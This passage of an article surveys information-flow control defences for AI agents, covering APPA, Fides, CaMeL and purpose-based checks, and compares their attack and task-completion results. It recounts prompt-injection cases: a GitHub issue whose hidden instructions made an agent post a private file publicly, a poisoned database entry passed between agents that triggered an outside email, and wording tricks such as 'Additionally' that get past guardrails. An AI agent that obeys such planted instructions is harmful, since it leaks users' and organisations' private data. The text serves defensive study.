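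The researchers hid instructions in the text of an issue they opened in a public repository. The agent followed them, read a file in a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. An attacker would have needed no password and no access to the organisation. The agent's permissions allowed it to read the issue, read the file and post the comment.

In March, before this demonstration, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described running the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall. It also warned that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues and comments. A firewall can't prevent that without blocking the agent's legitimate replies.

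The permissions were partly at fault. Noma's researchers recommend restricting agents to the access they strictly need, and an agent that only answers questions about a public repository shouldn't be able to read private ones. But a narrower grant isn't always possible. An agent that has to search private server code for the cause of a publicly reported bug must read both private data and untrusted content, then reply in public. A rule against combining those permissions would prevent the leak, but the agent couldn't do the task.

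Company data also reaches GitHub through agents' everyday work. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Permission to add images to a public repository covers a screenshot of a customer's bill as well as one of a test page.

### How information-flow control follows data

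Access control decides whether an agent may read a file. Information-flow control decides where the file's contents may go afterwards. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything derived from the data inherits the label. In APPA, a label has two parts, the set of people who may read the data and how far the system trusts its source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter value of each part:

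(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

Here R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. A language model may draw on anything in its context, which is all the text it has been given so far, so the simplest design keeps one label for the whole context. Applied to the GitHub case, it would work like this:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the agent's context |
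|---|---|---|
| The task begins | | everyone, trusted |
| The agent reads the public issue | everyone, untrusted | everyone, untrusted |
| The agent reads the private file | staff only, trusted | staff only, untrusted |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | | refused, because outsiders could read it |

The software refuses to post the comment because it may contain staff-only data and everyone could read it. This check doesn't require recognising the attack or understanding the comment, so the software would also refuse a comment that said only "Thanks, we're looking into it". In this design the label can only become stricter, so the agent can't post a public comment for the rest of the task.

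Fides reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the agent's context. When a tool returns an untrusted email, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If the agent needs information from the email, it can query a second model that has no tools.

Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The second model first answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar. The untrusted email influences the agent's plan only through the yes-or-no answer. An organisation can choose to accept that influence, though an attacker could still use an email to invent a meeting.

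CaMeL, which researchers introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that specifies the tool calls. It never sees what the tools return.
2. A second model, which has no tools, handles jobs such as summarising an email.
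3. An interpreter runs the program and records which data each value depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

A hostile email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. If the program pays an invoice when an email confirms delivery, an attacker can trigger the payment with a fake confirmation but can't make the program email the company's accounts to a stranger.

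### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The averages weight the four groups of tasks equally.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
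| Fides, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Enforcing the policy halved the ordinary agent's average task completion rate. Fides recovered some of the loss, but its rate was still 34 percentage points below the unprotected agent's. But successful attacks fell from 152 against the unprotected agent to none, by the researchers' own count.

The policy is supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a policy against following untrusted instructions can't make an exception because the user approves of the file. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent under the same policy grew from 8 points to 16.

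The share of tasks CaMeL completes also depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) republishes CaMeL's AgentDojo results for two models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks and between 49% and 54% in each of the other task groups. With o4-mini-high, it completed 74.3% of the travel tasks and between 63% and 81% in the others. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

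Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which an agent divided each task among specialised sub-agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran without data policies, so the loss came from fixing the plan in advance. If a search shows that the agent needs to look somewhere else, the program can do so only if the planning model included that possibility when writing it, and stronger models write programs that cover more possibilities.

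The same study found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. In one test, where every agent was running CaMeL, an agent had to summarise job applications from a database and have a second agent send the summary to a colleague. A hostile database entry ended up in the summary, which the first agent included in its instructions to the second. The second agent's planning model treated all of this text as its user's request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

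Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points. CaMeL's interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies. For example, a value can stay labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

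### Recovering from a refusal

Much of the lost work comes from agents that have no way forward after a refusal. When APPA refuses a call, it searches for something that would make the call acceptable. There are four possibilities:

- The agent completes a step that has to come first.
- A person or program with the necessary authority approves that exact call, once.
- Trusted software cleans the data, for example by removing personal details.
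- The agent does the restrictive reading in a separate branch, so that its main context keeps its label.

Suppose a support agent has to copy details from a public bug report into an internal database. If the agent reads the report itself, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer write to the database. Under APPA, a temporary branch reads the report and returns only the ticket number, the severity and the affected component. The software discards the rest of the branch's context, and if the organisation has decided to trust those three fields, the main agent can still write to the database. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the system, such as sending an email.

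Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. None of the attacks in 1,320 protected runs succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, the model and the prompt. On 20 business scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks with APPA and 90% to 92.5% with enforcement off. One model's completion rate on these scenarios fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so the remedies and branches helped the agent complete tasks but were not needed to stop these attacks.

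These results suggest that information-flow control can carry a much smaller penalty than the early figures for Fides and CaMeL imply, but they aren't directly comparable with those figures because Kravchenko and colleagues didn't use AgentDojo. They tested two configurations of Fides, which performed much worse than APPA on the business scenarios, but the policies they wrote for Fides left out some of the rules those scenarios tested, such as sending a document only to an exact recipient.

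### Tools that do more than they describe

Information-flow control, like effect contracts, works only if tools' descriptions are accurate. One of APPA's test scenarios includes a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. The tool's description says that the call will involve confidential data, so APPA checks the recipient before the tool runs. If the description mentioned only the email, the call would pass this first check. APPA would check again when the tool returned its result, but the email would already have been sent.

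Even an honest description of an operation can leave out an effect. A web search sends the search terms outside the company, although it looks read-only. If an agent searches for the name of a firm its employer secretly plans to buy, it reveals confidential information to the search provider. Costa and colleagues note that even searching the web can have effects visible to outsiders, such as an entry in a website's visitor statistics. A safe description would therefore classify a search as both reading and sending data.

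Signatures and trial runs can help with inaccurate descriptions. In ETDI, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool requires. The signature shows who wrote the definition and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it is true. SkillScope examines reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, then replays tasks to find actions that the task does not need. A replay can miss behaviour that occurs only on certain dates or with certain customers. For hosted tools, the most reliable limit is to send only data whose disclosure the organisation could accept.

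### Authorising by purpose

Some proposals would also make permission depend on the purpose of the action. A shop might let an agent read a customer's address to deliver an order but not to send advertising. Both requests use the same tool to read the same field, so a grant that specifies only the operation, resource and arguments must allow both or neither.

Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task, and CSAgent applies policies that depend on the user's intent and the circumstances. Suppose an agent is summarising email and a hostile message contains an instruction to forward a contract. Forwarding the contract doesn't contribute to the summary, so such a check could refuse the call even though the agent has permission to send mail, and even if nobody had anticipated that attack.

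This approach depends on a stated purpose, and a hijacked agent or an outsider can state a false one. In one of the attacks that Shim and colleagues review, Emily says that Mark has consented and that she is in a meeting with a specialist who needs the diagnosis. In an attack they devised, she creates a shared page for professional notes and invites Jane's agent to fill in its section, without asking for any information. The agent treats this as ordinary teamwork, so it doesn't apply its rules about requests for private information. FlowSeal, which checks the write regardless of the reason, reduced the leak rate for this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%.

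Wording can also mislead a model about whether an instruction belongs to its task. InfoQ reports that the guardrails in the GitHub demonstration failed when the hidden text used the word "Additionally". A reader quoted by InfoQ suggested that the word made a new instruction look like a continuation of the current task.

A purpose is more trustworthy when it comes directly from the user, but it still describes only what the access is for. An agent that read an address to arrange a delivery could use it in an advertisement an hour later. Preventing that would require adding the purpose to the data's label, so that software could check it again when the agent used the address.

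Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information and authority applies here. A stated purpose can inform a decision, but it can't grant permission. A purpose check should therefore be able to refuse a call or refer it to a person, but never to allow a call outside the grant:

allowed = within the grant and consistent with the purpose

Even if someone gets a false purpose past the check, the agent still has no more access than the grant gives it. The check is also stronger when it relies on records the agent can't change. For example, before releasing an address for a delivery, the shop's software can confirm that the customer has an unshipped order. This doesn't prove what the agent will do with the address, but it keeps the agent from getting the addresses of customers without one.
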